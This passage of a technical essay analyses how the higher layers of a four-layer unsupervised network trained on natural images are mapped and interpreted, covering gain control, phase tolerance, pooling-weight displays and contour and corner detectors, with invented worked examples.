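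Gain control also makes a second-layer unit's response to a probe depend partly on how many first-layer filters the probe activates. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 600 first-layer filters were orthogonal and of length one. Their squared outputs would then add up to 599 for every input. A probe that activates 5 of them equally would give each a squared output of about 120, and a second-layer unit that pools just one of the five, with a weight of 1, would have an output of $\log121\approx4.8$. If the probe activated 50 filters equally, each squared output would be about 12, and the second-layer output would fall to 2.6. Probes shaped roughly like the learned filters keep this effect small, whereas very long or very narrow ones would give weak responses at every location.

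### How much phase remains

A Gabor stimulus of any phase is a mixture of the even and odd ones:

$$G_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;G_{\text{even}}-\sin\varphi\;G_{\text{odd}}$$

where $G_{\text{odd}}$ has a sine in place of the cosine. The output of first-layer filter $k$ therefore follows a cosine of the phase, $z_k=R_k\cos(\varphi+\delta_k)$, as long as gain control scales all phases about equally. The amplitude $R_k$ measures how well the filter matches the probe's location, orientation and frequency, and $\delta_k$ depends on the filter's own phase. Squaring and pooling with the weights $q_k$ gives

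$$\sum_k q_kz_k^2=\frac12\sum_k q_kR_k^2\,\big[1+\cos(2\varphi+2\delta_k)\big].$$

The first part of the bracket does not depend on phase. The second part cancels only if the pooled filters have suitably different phases. The three invented second-layer units in this table have the same average pooled sum, 10, over all phases:

| Filters pooled | Pooled sum, lowest to highest | Output after the logarithm |
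|---|---|---|
| One | 0 to 20 | 0 to 3.04 |
| Two of equal strength, 45° apart | 2.9 to 17.1 | 1.37 to 2.89 |
| Two of equal strength, 90° apart | 10 throughout | 2.40 throughout |

The energy model uses a pair of filters 90° apart in phase. Training isn't guaranteed to produce such pairs, so some second-layer units may remain partly dependent on phase, and third-layer units that take input from them will be too.

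A fixed phase can hide a response at a whole row of locations. Suppose a second-layer unit pools a single odd, vertical filter with a cycle of 8 pixels, centred on a grid point, and the probes are all even and have the same frequency. The probe centred on the filter gives zero. A grid step of 4 pixels to either side moves the stripes by exactly half a cycle, which only swaps light and dark, so all the other probes in the row also give zero. The map would show no response to the filter's preferred orientation and frequency.

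Four phases, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, prevent this. The largest of the four responses shows how the unit responds when the stripes are in the best position, and the average shows how it responds when their position is unknown. For the pooled sum above, two phases 90° apart are enough, because the cosine terms cancel exactly in their average. This shortcut doesn't work for a third-layer unit, because its inputs have already passed through the logarithm and a second rescaling.

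### Stripes too fine for the network

Reducing a patch from 1,024 dimensions to 600 removes mostly fine detail. We can estimate where the cut falls by treating each dimension as a stripe pattern with some horizontal and vertical frequency. On a pixel grid, these frequencies fill a square with sides of one cycle per pixel. If the 600 retained dimensions are the coarsest patterns, they fill a disc of radius $f_c$ in that square, and

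$$\pi f_c^2=\frac{600}{1024},\qquad f_c\approx0.43\text{ cycles per pixel}.$$

The finest stripes that reach the first layer therefore have a cycle of about 2.3 pixels. The components of real photographs don't follow this pattern exactly, but the estimate is good enough for choosing probes. It gives quite different limits for related models:

| Model | Patch size in pixels | Dimensions kept | Finest cycle, estimated |
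|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network of 2018 | 32 by 32 | 600 | 2.3 pixels |
| Smaller, faster version in *CNCE matlab* | 25 by 25 | 160 | 3.5 pixels |
| Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2012 model of whole scenes | 32 by 32 | 200 | 4.0 pixels |

A probe beyond the limit doesn't necessarily produce a weak response. In the smaller version, for example, a Gabor stimulus with a cycle of 2.5 pixels and an envelope of $\sigma=3$ pixels has a frequency of 0.40 cycles per pixel, well above the limit of 0.29. Its envelope spreads its energy over a band of frequencies, and about a thousandth of that energy lies below the limit. The dimension reduction lets only this part through, and gain control then rescales it to the same length as any other input.

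The first layer thus receives a full-strength pattern with wider stripes than the stimulus on the experimenter's list, with a cycle of at least 3.5 pixels. The pattern also covers a larger area, because a narrow band of frequencies can't be confined to a small place. The plot shows a small circle, which indicates fine stripes at a precise location, even though the response was to coarser stripes spread more widely. With still finer probes, almost everything that survives may be rounding error.

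The problem isn't visible from the map alone, but it is easy to check for. Before whitening, the experimenter can compute what share of each probe's energy lies in the retained dimensions and leave out probes that would lose most of their energy. When Gutmann and Hyvärinen trained their two-layer model, they similarly avoided image patches with very small variance, so that the rescaling would not divide by a small number.

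The border of the patch causes a milder version of the same error. A probe with $\sigma=4$ pixels, centred 2 pixels from the left edge, loses about 30% of its envelope. In a corner, 2 pixels from both edges, it loses about half. Gain control rescales what is left, so the response may not drop even though the network received only part of the pattern. For coarse stimuli, responses at the outer positions of an 8 by 8 grid are therefore less reliable than those in the middle.

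Whitening also affects the choice of frequencies. It divides each component by its standard deviation, and since photographs contain little fine detail, this amplifies fine stripes. The weights of a first-layer unit, converted back to pixels, therefore exaggerate the fine part of what it detects. For each unit of their two-layer model, Gutmann and Hyvärinen printed both the weights and the image that produces the largest output after gain control. Some units whose weights looked like noise responded most strongly to coarse patterns. The image that produces the largest output is therefore a better guide than the weights to the Gabor frequencies a network can respond to.

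### A map worked out by hand

In this invented example, a third-layer unit responds along part of a curve. The experimenter probes it at A (10, 8), B (14, 16) and C (22, 20), measured in pixels from the left and bottom edges of the patch. The stimuli have a cycle of 8 pixels and $\sigma=4$ pixels. In the polar plots, a radius of 4 pixels stands for the largest response, and negative responses have a radius of zero. The table gives the best response over four phases, with the radius in pixels in brackets.

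| Location | Vertical stripes | Rising to the right | Horizontal stripes | Falling to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lower left | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.9 (1.8) | −0.4 (0) | 0.5 (1.0) |
| B, middle | 0.8 (1.6) | 1.6 (3.2) | 0.7 (1.4) | −0.6 (0) |
| C, upper right | −0.5 (0) | 0.7 (1.4) | 1.2 (2.4) | 0.4 (0.8) |

The plot at A is a narrow upright figure, 8 pixels tall. At B the figure is 6.4 pixels long and tilts up to the right, and at C it is 4.8 pixels long and lies almost flat. Following the long axes from A through B to C, we can read the map as a contour that starts vertical and bends to the right as it rises.

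Four orientations are a coarse sample, but their relative responses help refine the estimate of the preferred orientation. A standard method represents each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose angle is twice the stripe angle, adds the four arrows, and halves the angle of the total. Doubling the angles makes stripes at 0° and 180° count as the same. With angles measured from the horizontal, the estimates are 85° at A, 46° at B and 5° at C, so the preferred orientation turns by 80° between the lower left and the upper right. A quarter circle of radius 12 pixels, centred at (22, 8), passes through or very near all three locations, and its direction at each closely matches the estimate.

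The same table produces a different map if each location has its own scale. All three figures become 8 pixels long, and the map no longer shows that the unit responds less strongly at C than at A. A location with only weak, accidental responses would also get a full-sized figure. A single scale for the whole unit avoids both problems, though it can shrink real but weak preferences until they are hard to see.

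Negative responses are harder to plot. Setting them to zero hides that stripes falling to the right at B reduce the unit's output. Plotting their absolute values would be worse, because the −0.6 at B would become a lobe 1.2 pixels from the centre and look like a weak preference for the orientation that suppresses the unit. Colour can show the sign. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used it this way when they drew the third layer of their 2012 model from its weights, without probing. They drew each second-layer unit as a small icon, red if its activity raised the third-layer output and blue if it lowered it. The pictures showed that many units combined horizontal activity with an absence of vertical activity, or the reverse. A polar plot with no negative part would show only half of that arrangement.

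The choice of phase could change how we interpret the contour. Suppose the response to horizontal stripes at C comes mainly from a second-layer unit that pools one horizontal filter. If the experimenter had used only the phase 90° away from that filter's own, the unit's output would have been zero. The 1.2 in the table would have shrunk or vanished, and the map would have shown a short contour leaning to the right, with no bend towards the horizontal.

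## How pooling strength is measured

The maps of the third-layer units come from probing. For the pooling layers, Ceylan and Gutmann use a simpler display, which shows the units that a second- or fourth-layer unit pools as icons with a thin bar under each. The icons are first-layer filters for the second layer, and the space-orientation receptive fields of third-layer units for the fourth. The length of each bar shows the pooling strength, which comes directly from the weights, so no Gabor stimulus or photograph affects it.

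### From weights to bars

The pooling weight that unit $j$ gives to unit $k$ is the square of a learned raw weight, $q_{jk}=w_{jk}^2$. The length of the bar is that pooling weight divided by the largest one unit $j$ has:

$$\text{bar}_{jk}=\frac{q_{jk}}{\max_k q_{jk}}$$

Here is the calculation for an invented unit with four inputs:

| Raw weight | Pooling weight | Bar | Running share of the total |
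|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 100% |

The figures show only enough icons to account for 90% of the sum of the weights, so this unit would get two icons and the other two inputs would be invisible. (The captions speak of the sum of the "weight vector", a term the paper also uses for the raw weights. By that count 3 and 2 make up only 77% of the total, and a third icon would appear.)

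The second-layer figure also shows at most ten icons per unit. A unit that pooled 30 filters equally would show ten full bars, and a reader couldn't tell that they cover only a third of its weights. The fourth-layer captions mention no such limit.

Each unit has its own scale, so its bars can't be compared with another unit's. Pooling weights of 9 and 4 give the same two bars as 0.09 and 0.04, but the two units behave differently because the 1 added before the logarithm doesn't scale with the weights. If both filters output 5, the first unit outputs 5.79 and the second outputs 1.45.

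A display of a few icons works because most pooling weights are practically zero. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's three-layer model of whole scenes, 50 second-layer units pool 100 filters. Of the resulting 5,000 weights, 94.5% were below $10^{-6}$ and 5.1% were above 10, which leaves about five substantial weights per unit and hardly any of intermediate size. In *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, Köster and Hyvärinen (2009) found a similar pattern with a different training method. More than 10,000 of their 14,400 weights fell into the lowest bin of the histogram.

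In the 2018 network, the squaring probably encourages this. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $2w$ times the gradient with respect to $q$, so under plain gradient descent with small steps, a pooling weight changes roughly in proportion to its own size. A weight of 0.01 changes a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient with respect to $q$, so weights that start small tend to stay small compared with the others.

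The number of icons also depends on how the modeller limits the overall size of each unit's weights. When Köster and Hyvärinen held the sum of the weights constant, all the units pooled a few filters. When they held the sum of squares constant instead, a second group of units appeared that pooled many more filters and were less selective for location.

### Why the second layer resembles a maximum

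A second-layer unit's output roughly follows the largest of the pooled filter outputs because squaring widens the gaps between them. The largest one supplies most of the sum, and after the logarithm the rest add little. The unit in this table pools four filters, each with a weight of 1:

| Filter outputs | Sum of squares | Unit's output | Output if only the largest counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
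| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 114 | 4.74 | 4.62 |
| 20, 3, 2, 1 | 414 | 6.03 | 5.99 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 400 | 5.99 | 4.62 |

Adding three weaker outputs raises the result by 0.13, while doubling the largest raises it by a further 1.28. More generally, if $n$ filters have a weight of 1 and the largest absolute output is $m$, the sum of squares lies between $m^2$ and $nm^2$. The unit's output $z$ therefore satisfies

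$$\log(m^2+1)\;\le\; z\;\le\;\log(m^2+1)+\log n.$$

For four filters, the margin is at most 1.39, however large $m$ becomes. Strictly, the unit approximates the logarithm of the squared maximum, which increases with the maximum but isn't equal to it.

The approximation is worst in the last row of the table, where four filters at 10 give the same output as one filter at 20 with the others at 0. This should be uncommon on photographs, since the filters' outputs are sparse and one of them usually stands out. The departure from a true maximum is useful in one case, an energy-model pair of filters 90° apart in phase. If each has an amplitude of 10, the larger absolute output varies between 7.1 and 10 as the stripes shift, but the sum of squares stays at 100, so the pooled output is steadier than a true maximum.

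In their three-layer model, Gutmann and Hyvärinen correlated each second-layer output with the largest absolute output among the filters that unit pooled. They counted a filter as pooled if its weight exceeded 0.001. The correlation was 0.81 for natural images. When they replaced the learned weights with random positive weights with the same sum for each unit, the correlation fell to 0.18.

The correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that the units behave roughly like a maximum. The comparison with 0.18 is less informative about what training achieved, because the random weights were spread over all 100 filters, and a sum of that many squares is closer to an average than to a maximum. Five randomly chosen filters per unit would have been a harder baseline, and might well have given a high correlation too, since any sum of a few sparse, squared outputs tends to follow its largest term. Checking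 that the units pool *similar* filters, which is what makes them useful for tolerating small changes, requires looking at the icons.

### Bars in the fourth layer

The fourth layer adds signed third-layer outputs, so the same bars represent a different operation. Unlike in the second layer, a single strong input has no advantage over several weaker ones with the same weighted sum. For example, if a fourth-layer unit pools two third-layer units with weights of 1, inputs of 4 and 0 give an output of 4, and so do inputs of 2 and 2.

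A long bar means that the pooled unit can raise the output a lot when its own output is positive and lower it just as much when its own output is negative. In the second layer, a pooled filter can only raise the sum.

Ceylan and Gutmann relate this preference for inputs that are strong together and share a sign to the detection of sign congruency, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen described in *Learning features by contrasting natural images with noise* (2009). The 2009 model was a classifier with a single layer of 100 features, trained to separate whitened image patches from white noise. Training also determined the function applied to each feature's output. The learned function was positive for positive outputs and, roughly, negative for negative ones. The classifier therefore classified a patch as natural if several features responded strongly with the same sign, while responses of opposite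 sign offset each other. It made fewer errors than a classifier with a fixed function that ignored sign, so the signs carried information about photographs. This result makes sign-sensitive pooling plausible for the fourth layer, but the 2009 features were plain Gabor-like filters, so it does not show that such pooling is the best rule for third-layer outputs.

### A large weight and a large contribution

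A pooling weight measures how much a unit contributes relative to its output, or to its squared output in the second layer. Its total contribution also depends on how large its output usually is.

The size of a first-layer output $z_k$ depends on the length of the filter's weight vector, $\lVert\mathbf w_k\rVert$. On whitened data, the average of $z_k^2$ is roughly $\lVert\mathbf w_k\rVert^2$. If a second-layer unit gives pooling weights of 9 and 4 to two filters of length 1 and 2, their average contributions to the sum are about $9\times1=9$ and $4\times4=16$. The second filter contributes almost twice as much as the first, even though its bar is only 0.44 as long.

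The same function can produce different bars because, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen point out for their two-layer model, dividing a filter by $\gamma$ and multiplying its pooling weights by $\gamma^2$ leaves the output unchanged. In the example, halving the second filter means raising its pooling weight from 4 to 16, which makes its bar the longest without changing the network's response to any image. Gutmann and Hyvärinen removed this ambiguity by rescaling all filters to length one before displaying the weights. Ceylan and Gutmann do not mention doing so. If the first-layer filters of the 2018 network differ much in length, its printed bars are inaccurate measures of the average contributions. Anyone with the trained weights can correct this by multiplying each pooling weight by the squared length of its filter.

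In the fourth layer, correlations between the pooled units matter as well. Let a unit pool A, B and C with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.8, where each has a standard deviation of 1 and A is uncorrelated with the other two. If B and C have a correlation of 0.9, they usually push the output in the same direction. The variance of the output is then

$$1^2+0.8^2+0.8^2+2(0.8)(0.8)(0.9)\approx3.43.$$

A accounts for 29% of it, while B and C account for 35% each (splitting the shared term equally between them), even though A has the longest bar. If the correlation is −0.9 instead, the bars are still 1.00, 0.80 and 0.80, but B and C nearly cancel and A accounts for 89%.

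The logarithm in the second layer causes a further complication, and it affects the Gabor maps directly. A Gabor probe activates only a few first-layer filters, so a filter with a small pooling weight may be the only one of a unit's inputs to respond. For the unit with pooling weights 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, suppose that four probes each activate just one of the filters, with an output of 5:

| Bar in the figure | Weighted square | Unit's output | Share of the largest output |
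|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 225 | 5.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 | 100 | 4.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.11 | 25 | 3.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 6.25 | 1.98 | 0.37 |

The 90% rule leaves the third filter out of the figure, yet a probe that matches it produces 60% of the strongest response. The effect is smaller when filter outputs are weaker. At an output of 1, the third filter's share is 30% and the fourth's is 10%. Still, a response in a map where no displayed filter lies may come from an input that the bars left out rather than from a problem with the probes.

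### Measuring the response to a shifting grating

Another approach is to measure what pooling does to a unit's responses. Tolerance to phase is the usual choice, because physiologists already have a number for it, the F1/F0 ratio. They present a grating at the neuron's preferred orientation and spatial frequency and let the stripes drift, so that the phase $\varphi$ runs through all 360°. F0 is the average response. F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle:

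$$F_0=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} r(\varphi)\,d\varphi,\qquad F_1=\frac1\pi\left|\int_0^{2\pi} r(\varphi)\,e^{-i\varphi}\,d\varphi\right|$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 2 when responses can't be negative. By convention, neurons with a ratio above 1 are classed as simple and those with a ratio below 1 as complex. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* applies the same boundary to the units of an artificial network.

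Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016), in *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction*, used the ratio to test an unusually simple way of learning to pool. They trained 192 Gabor-like filters by ICA on 100,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and set every negative output to zero, a step known as half-rectification. They then applied PCA to the 192 rectified outputs, kept the 24 components with the most variance, and converted the result back into 192 numbers. If the rows of $\bar E$ are the 24 components, the whole operation is a multiplication by

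$$P=\bar E^{\mathsf T}\bar E.$$

Each row of $P$ contains the pooling weights of one unit. The first components describe coarse structure, such as a broad region where filters of similar orientation are active together. Dropping the other 168 components removes the differences between these filters, so each pooled unit combines filters of similar orientation at nearby positions.

The number of retained components determines how widely a unit pools. Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the squared weights in a row add up to the unit's weight on its own filter. With 24 components, that weight averages $24/192=1/8$. A row with this average weight would pool 8 filters if all its nonzero weights were equal. The same estimate gives 4 filters for 48 components and 16 for 12. Real rows have unequal weights, but Hosoya and Hyvärinen found that the pooled regions grew as they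 reduced the number of components from 48 to 24 and then 12.

To measure phase tolerance, Hosoya and Hyvärinen presented gratings that filled the whole patch and found the orientation and frequency with the highest response averaged over phase. They then varied the phase at those settings. All the pooled units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1, though few came close to 0. Keeping fewer components lowered the ratios further and hardly affected the tuning to orientation and frequency. Wider pooling in the weights therefore produced more phase tolerance in the responses. When they whitened the outputs and kept all the components, the pooling broke down and the units became strongly sensitive to phase again.

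They also tried full rectification, which replaces each negative output with its absolute value, and the ratios fell almost to zero. This result says less about the pooling than it might seem to. Shifting a grating by 180° only changes the sign of a linear filter's output, so with full rectification the response repeats every half cycle and has no component that rises and falls once per cycle. F1 is zero whatever the weights are. A few idealised cases, with filters of amplitude 1, show how far the ratio and the actual variation can diverge:

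| Combination of filters | Response, lowest to highest | F1/F0 |
|---|---|---|
| One, half-rectified | 0 to 1 | 1.57 |
| Two, half-rectified, 90° apart | 0 to 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Two, half-rectified, 180° apart | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Four, half-rectified, in steps of 90° | 1 to 1.41 | 0 |
| One, squared | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The third case is close to one in *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, where a model unit had a ratio of 0.02 because it received connections of the same sign from two inputs whose receptive fields were negatives of each other. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* criticizes models that use squaring or full rectification because these operations build in the tolerance to swapping light and dark. It argues that a model of the cortex should explain how this tolerance is learned.

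The last row applies to the 2018 network. Its second layer squares the filter outputs, so F1 is zero for every second-layer unit, even one that pools a single filter and whose response drops to zero twice per cycle. The standard test would therefore classify every second-layer unit as complex without measuring its pooling. F1 is also zero in the layers above. A third-layer unit's average response can also be zero or negative, and then the ratio has no useful meaning.

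A more suitable measure for such a network is how far the response falls between the best phase and the worst. Köster and Hyvärinen examined this in a model that also squares its filter outputs. For each second-layer unit, they built a Gabor stimulus from the weighted average of the pooled filters' parameters, then varied one parameter over 100 values while holding the others fixed. They compared units trained on a frozen first layer with units trained jointly with it. In the most phase-tolerant tenth of units, the response still varied by 40% with phase when the first layer was frozen, but hardly at all when both layers were trained together. Tuning to position, orientation and frequency differed little between the two groups.

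Ceylan and Gutmann froze each layer before training the next, so their second-layer units may well retain a similar sensitivity to phase. The two models differ in training objective and patch size, so the 40% from one may not hold for the other. The bars can't show how sensitive the units are to phase, because they give only the strength of each connection, not the phases of the filters. Two full bars look the same whether their filters share a phase or are 90° apart, but the response is steady only when the filters are 90° apart.

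A response-based measure can depend on the contrast of the stimulus. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex* reports that the responses of some neurons in cats and monkeys depend on phase at low contrast but not at high contrast. Gain control at the input largely rules this out in the 2018 network, but the result still depends on the stage at which the response is measured. In the earlier example of two filters 45° apart in phase, the lowest pooled sum is 17% of the highest, but after the logarithm the figure is 47%, so the same unit looks considerably more tolerant of phase. Köster and Hyvärinen measured the pooled sum without the final nonlinearity, and a comparison with their figures would have to do the same.

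## What the mapped third- and fourth-layer units respond to

The first two layers of the 2018 network learned much the same features as earlier models of natural images, though the architecture did not require either layer to do so. According to Ceylan and Gutmann, the first layer contains Gabor-like filters, and the second-layer units tend to pool filters of similar orientation, frequency and location.

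The conditional training method probably had little effect on the first-layer filters, since the original noise-contrastive method produced similar ones. However, Ceylan and Gutmann compared the two methods only early in training. They started both from the same weights and printed 100 filters from each after every ten gradient steps, stopping after 110 steps.

For the second layer, they print eight of the 200 units, picked at random rather than for clarity. Eight is a small sample, though. Even if all eight pool similar filters, the share of such units in the whole layer could be as low as about 70% (at the 95% confidence level).

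### Contours in the third layer

Ceylan and Gutmann describe the 60 third-layer units as detectors of longer contours, some straight and some bent. On the maps, the long axes of neighbouring polar plots line up along a straight contour and turn gradually along a bent one. The supplement shows the maps of all 60 units, along with patches that strongly activate them.

Ceylan and Gutmann's description is informal, with no count of the straight and bent contours and no measure of length or curvature. One could count them from the maps by estimating the preferred orientation at each location with a strong response, following each contour from end to end, and classing it as bent if the orientation turns by more than, say, 30°. Hosoya and Hyvärinen sorted the units of a related model into types in 2015, and Hyvärinen mentions that they found a new type related to corner detection.

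Each Gabor stimulus covers only one stretch of a contour, so a map never directly shows a unit's response to the whole of it. We have to infer that response from the pieces. The inference is reasonable for a third-layer unit, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, but the gain control before the layer limits how much each extra piece adds. Suppose a contour has $n$ pieces, each piece activates a different input, and the unit gives these inputs equal weight. Gain control keeps the sum of the squared inputs constant. If the $n$ inputs share the activity equally, each has $1/\sqrt n$ of the value it would have alone, and the response to the whole contour is

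$$n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\sqrt n$$

times the response to one piece. Four pieces together therefore give twice the response to one. Real inputs overlap and don't correspond so neatly to pieces of a contour, but a long contour should still activate such a unit more than any single probe does.

The training objective may explain these units. An edge in a photograph often continues well beyond the area of one first-layer filter, so it activates a line of second-layer units. Adding noise to the patch tends to break up this line of activity. A third-layer unit that adds up the activity along the line therefore helps to tell the photograph from the noisy copy.

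Ceylan and Gutmann report no control with noise images, so it is unclear how often a contour appears on a map by chance. The most obvious control, retraining the network on Gaussian noise instead of photographs, would not answer the question. Adding noise to whitened Gaussian noise only increases its variance, and gain control removes that difference. The classifier could not tell the originals from the noisy copies, so the network would learn nothing.

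A better control would keep the first two layers unchanged, give the third layer random weights, and draw its maps in the same way. Neighbouring probes overlap, so even these maps would change somewhat gradually from place to place, and a few would probably seem to contain a short contour. Someone who didn't know which maps came from the trained layer could sort both sets. In their 2012 model of whole scenes, Gutmann and Hyvärinen compared learned weights with random ones only for the second layer's pooling.

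### Units 4 and 19 in the fourth layer

The main paper discusses two of the 30 fourth-layer units, and the supplement shows all 30. Unit 4 pools third-layer units that share a preferred orientation but differ in preferred spatial frequency. It therefore responds to stripes of different widths but remains selective for their orientation.

Such a unit responds more strongly to an edge than to a set of stripes. A sharp edge contains stripe patterns of many frequencies, all with the same orientation and lined up at the edge, whereas a Gabor stimulus contains only a narrow band of frequencies. If an edge activates three of the pooled units equally, the calculation above gives about 1.7 times the response to stripes that activate only one. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) reports similar pooling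 from a model with more restrictive assumptions.

Unit 19 responds to coarse vertical and horizontal structure that bends around the lower left corner. Ceylan and Gutmann call it a low-frequency corner detector. Like every unit above the first layer, it responds the same way to a dark corner on a light background as to a light corner on a dark background.

How well the name fits depends on whether the unit needs both arms of the corner. In slides on a three-layer model, Hyvärinen relates selectivity to a logical AND, which a minimum can represent, and tolerance to a logical OR, which a maximum can represent. The fourth layer of the 2018 network uses a weighted sum, which behaves like neither. The table compares the minimum, maximum and weighted sum for an invented fourth-layer unit that pools one third-layer unit for vertical contours and one for horizontal contours, with equal weights. The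 squares of the two inputs add up to 4 in every case, as they would if only these two units were active after gain control.

| Stimulus | Vertical input | Horizontal input | Minimum | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Vertical contour alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Horizontal contour alone | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the sum, the corner gives the largest response, but one contour alone still gives 71% of that response. A unit that took the minimum would not respond to the single contour at all.

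The learned threshold can make the sum more selective. If the threshold parameter $b_j$ is −2 and we treat the threshold as sharp, the corner adds 0.83 to the patch's score and a single contour adds nothing. Ceylan and Gutmann don't report unit 19's threshold or its response to each arm alone. Measuring both would take very little work. Until someone does, "corner detector" is best read as describing the stimulus the unit probably responds to most.

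### The strongest photographs

Ceylan and Gutmann also ran a batch of 10,000 inputs through the network and printed the 30 patches that gave each fourth-layer unit its largest responses. A bar under each patch shows the unit's response to it relative to the strongest. They place the patches beside the maps for the reader to compare by eye.

The photograph patches are useful because they don't depend on the choice of Gabor stimuli. If the patches that activate unit 19 most all contain a coarse edge turning around the lower left corner, the shape in its map is more than a by-product of probing with isolated stripes. A patch can also contain both arms of a corner at once, which no single probe does. If patches with only one arm appear among the strongest 30, that would be evidence against a strict AND of the two arms.

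The image patches that most strongly activate unit 4 are less informative than the Gabor probes. A sharp edge activates both a unit that pools many frequencies and a unit that responds to just one, so the strongest patches for the two units could look almost the same. Only stimuli confined to a narrow frequency band, such as Gabor stimuli, can distinguish them.

The 30 patches are the top 0.3% of the batch, and they can miss what a unit responds to most. If its preferred pattern occurs in one patch out of 5,000, the batch would contain about two examples, and the other 28 patches would show patterns that produce weaker responses. Also, if the batch came from the 11 training photographs, each supplied about 900 patches, so several of the strongest 30 may show the same branch or horizon in slightly different positions, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

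The image patches that activate a unit most strongly do not show which features have no effect on it. Many photographs with a long vertical edge have little horizontal structure in the same small area, so a unit suppressed by horizontal structure and a unit unaffected by it could have similar top patches. Comparing responses to patches that share the vertical edge but differ in horizontal structure would distinguish the two.

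Ceylan and Gutmann also don't test whether a map predicts a unit's responses to new images. One could measure the energy of a few thousand new patches at every location, orientation and frequency on the probing grid, weight the measurements by the unit's map, and add them up for each patch. The correlation between this sum and the actual response would show how much of the unit's behaviour the map captures. This test would include the many patches that produce middling responses, which the top 30 leave out. Noise patches would also be useful, because if some activated unit 19 as strongly as the printed photographs do, a large response would not be good evidence of a corner.

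### Suppression in the earlier three-layer models

Gutmann and Hyvärinen drew coloured icons for third-layer units in their 2012 model. Each icon shows the calculated pattern of second-layer activity that would produce the unit's largest output. The icons cover all the units in a version with 10 third-layer units and a selection from a version with 100. The model's second layer, which was trained on whole scenes, pooled over wider areas than the same kind of layer trained on cropped patches.

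Many of these units pair horizontal activity with vertical inactivity, a pattern vision researchers call orientation inhibition. Other units combine activity in one place with inactivity in neighbouring second-layer units of the same orientation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen link this arrangement to sharper orientation tuning and to end-stopping, in which a neuron's response drops when a line exceeds a certain length.

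End-stopping follows directly from signed weights. Let a third-layer unit give a weight of 1 to a second-layer unit for vertical structure in the middle of the image, and −0.5 to similar units just above and below it. A short vertical bar that activates only the middle one, with an output of 1, gives a response of 1. A long bar that activates all three equally gives $1-0.5-0.5=0$. (Whitening and rescaling change the numbers in the real model, but the negative weights have the same effect.)

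An end-stopped unit responds best to short contours, so this finding fits poorly with the longer contours of the 2018 network. The difference may come partly from the images, since whole scenes have a typical layout that random crops lack. It may also come partly from the displays, because the 2012 icons include suppression but the 2018 polar plots may not. If the plots do omit it, a unit with inhibitory regions at both ends of a contour would look like an ordinary contour detector.

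The calculation behind the icons can produce a pattern of second-layer activity that no image causes, because overlapping filters tend to become active together. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore ran 50,000 scenes through the model and printed those with the largest and smallest outputs for three third-layer units. They found that these scenes matched the icons well, and that the scenes that activated each unit most belonged to a well-defined category. They suggested that the outputs might therefore describe overall properties of a scene, but cautioned that this needed more investigation. The scenes with the smallest outputs are especially helpful because they are direct examples of what suppresses a unit, and the 2018 supplement has no equivalent of them.

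According to Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2013 paper covers both cropped patches and whole shrunken images. Ceylan and Gutmann consider the contours in their third layer largely consistent with its findings. Hyvärinen's slides show three third-layer units, numbered 4, 12 and 28, each with an inhibitory receptive field next to the ordinary one. An inhibitory map for each of the 60 units in the 2018 network would show whether they also have regions at the ends of their contours where a matching stripe pattern lowers the response.

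## Comparison with models whose early stages were set by hand

Ceylan and Gutmann's network learned every layer from photographs, whereas several earlier models from Hyvärinen's group learned only the top layer. In those models, the layer below was a fixed bank of model complex cells, each an energy unit with one even and one odd Gabor filter. The modeller passed photographs through this bank and trained the layer above. Fixing the bank saved a great deal of computation and made the trained layer easy to draw.

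### Inputs with labels

In a fixed bank, the modeller chooses the location, orientation and spatial frequency of every complex cell, so we know which image feature each of a higher unit's weights applies to. The 217th weight, for example, might apply to a complex cell that responds to vertical stripes of medium width near the top left corner. We can therefore draw the unit from its weights, without probing it, by putting a small ellipse at each complex cell's location, tilting it to match the cell's orientation, and making it brighter for larger weights.

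Learned layers don't come with these labels. We could fit a Gabor function to each first-layer filter of the 2018 network and recover its location, orientation and frequency. But a second-layer unit pools several filters that may differ in all three, and whitening then mixes the 200 pooled outputs. Probing with Gabor stimuli avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the location, orientation and frequency of each stimulus, however the network transforms it.

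The two kinds of map can disagree, though, even for the same unit. ICA describes the output $x_k$ of each complex cell as a sum of contributions from higher features, and it computes the value $s_i$ of each feature from the complex cells:

$$x_k=\sum_i a_{ki}\,s_i,\qquad s_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k$$

The older maps show the coefficients $a_{ki}$, which together form the feature's basis vector. A Gabor map measures responses, so it depends on the weights $w_{ik}$. The matrices of coefficients and weights are inverses of each other, and they can look very different.

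Suppose there are only two complex cells, one in the middle of a line and one at its end. A "long" feature contributes equally to both, and a "short" feature contributes only to the middle one:

$$x_{\text{mid}}=s_{\text{long}}+s_{\text{short}},\qquad x_{\text{end}}=s_{\text{long}}$$

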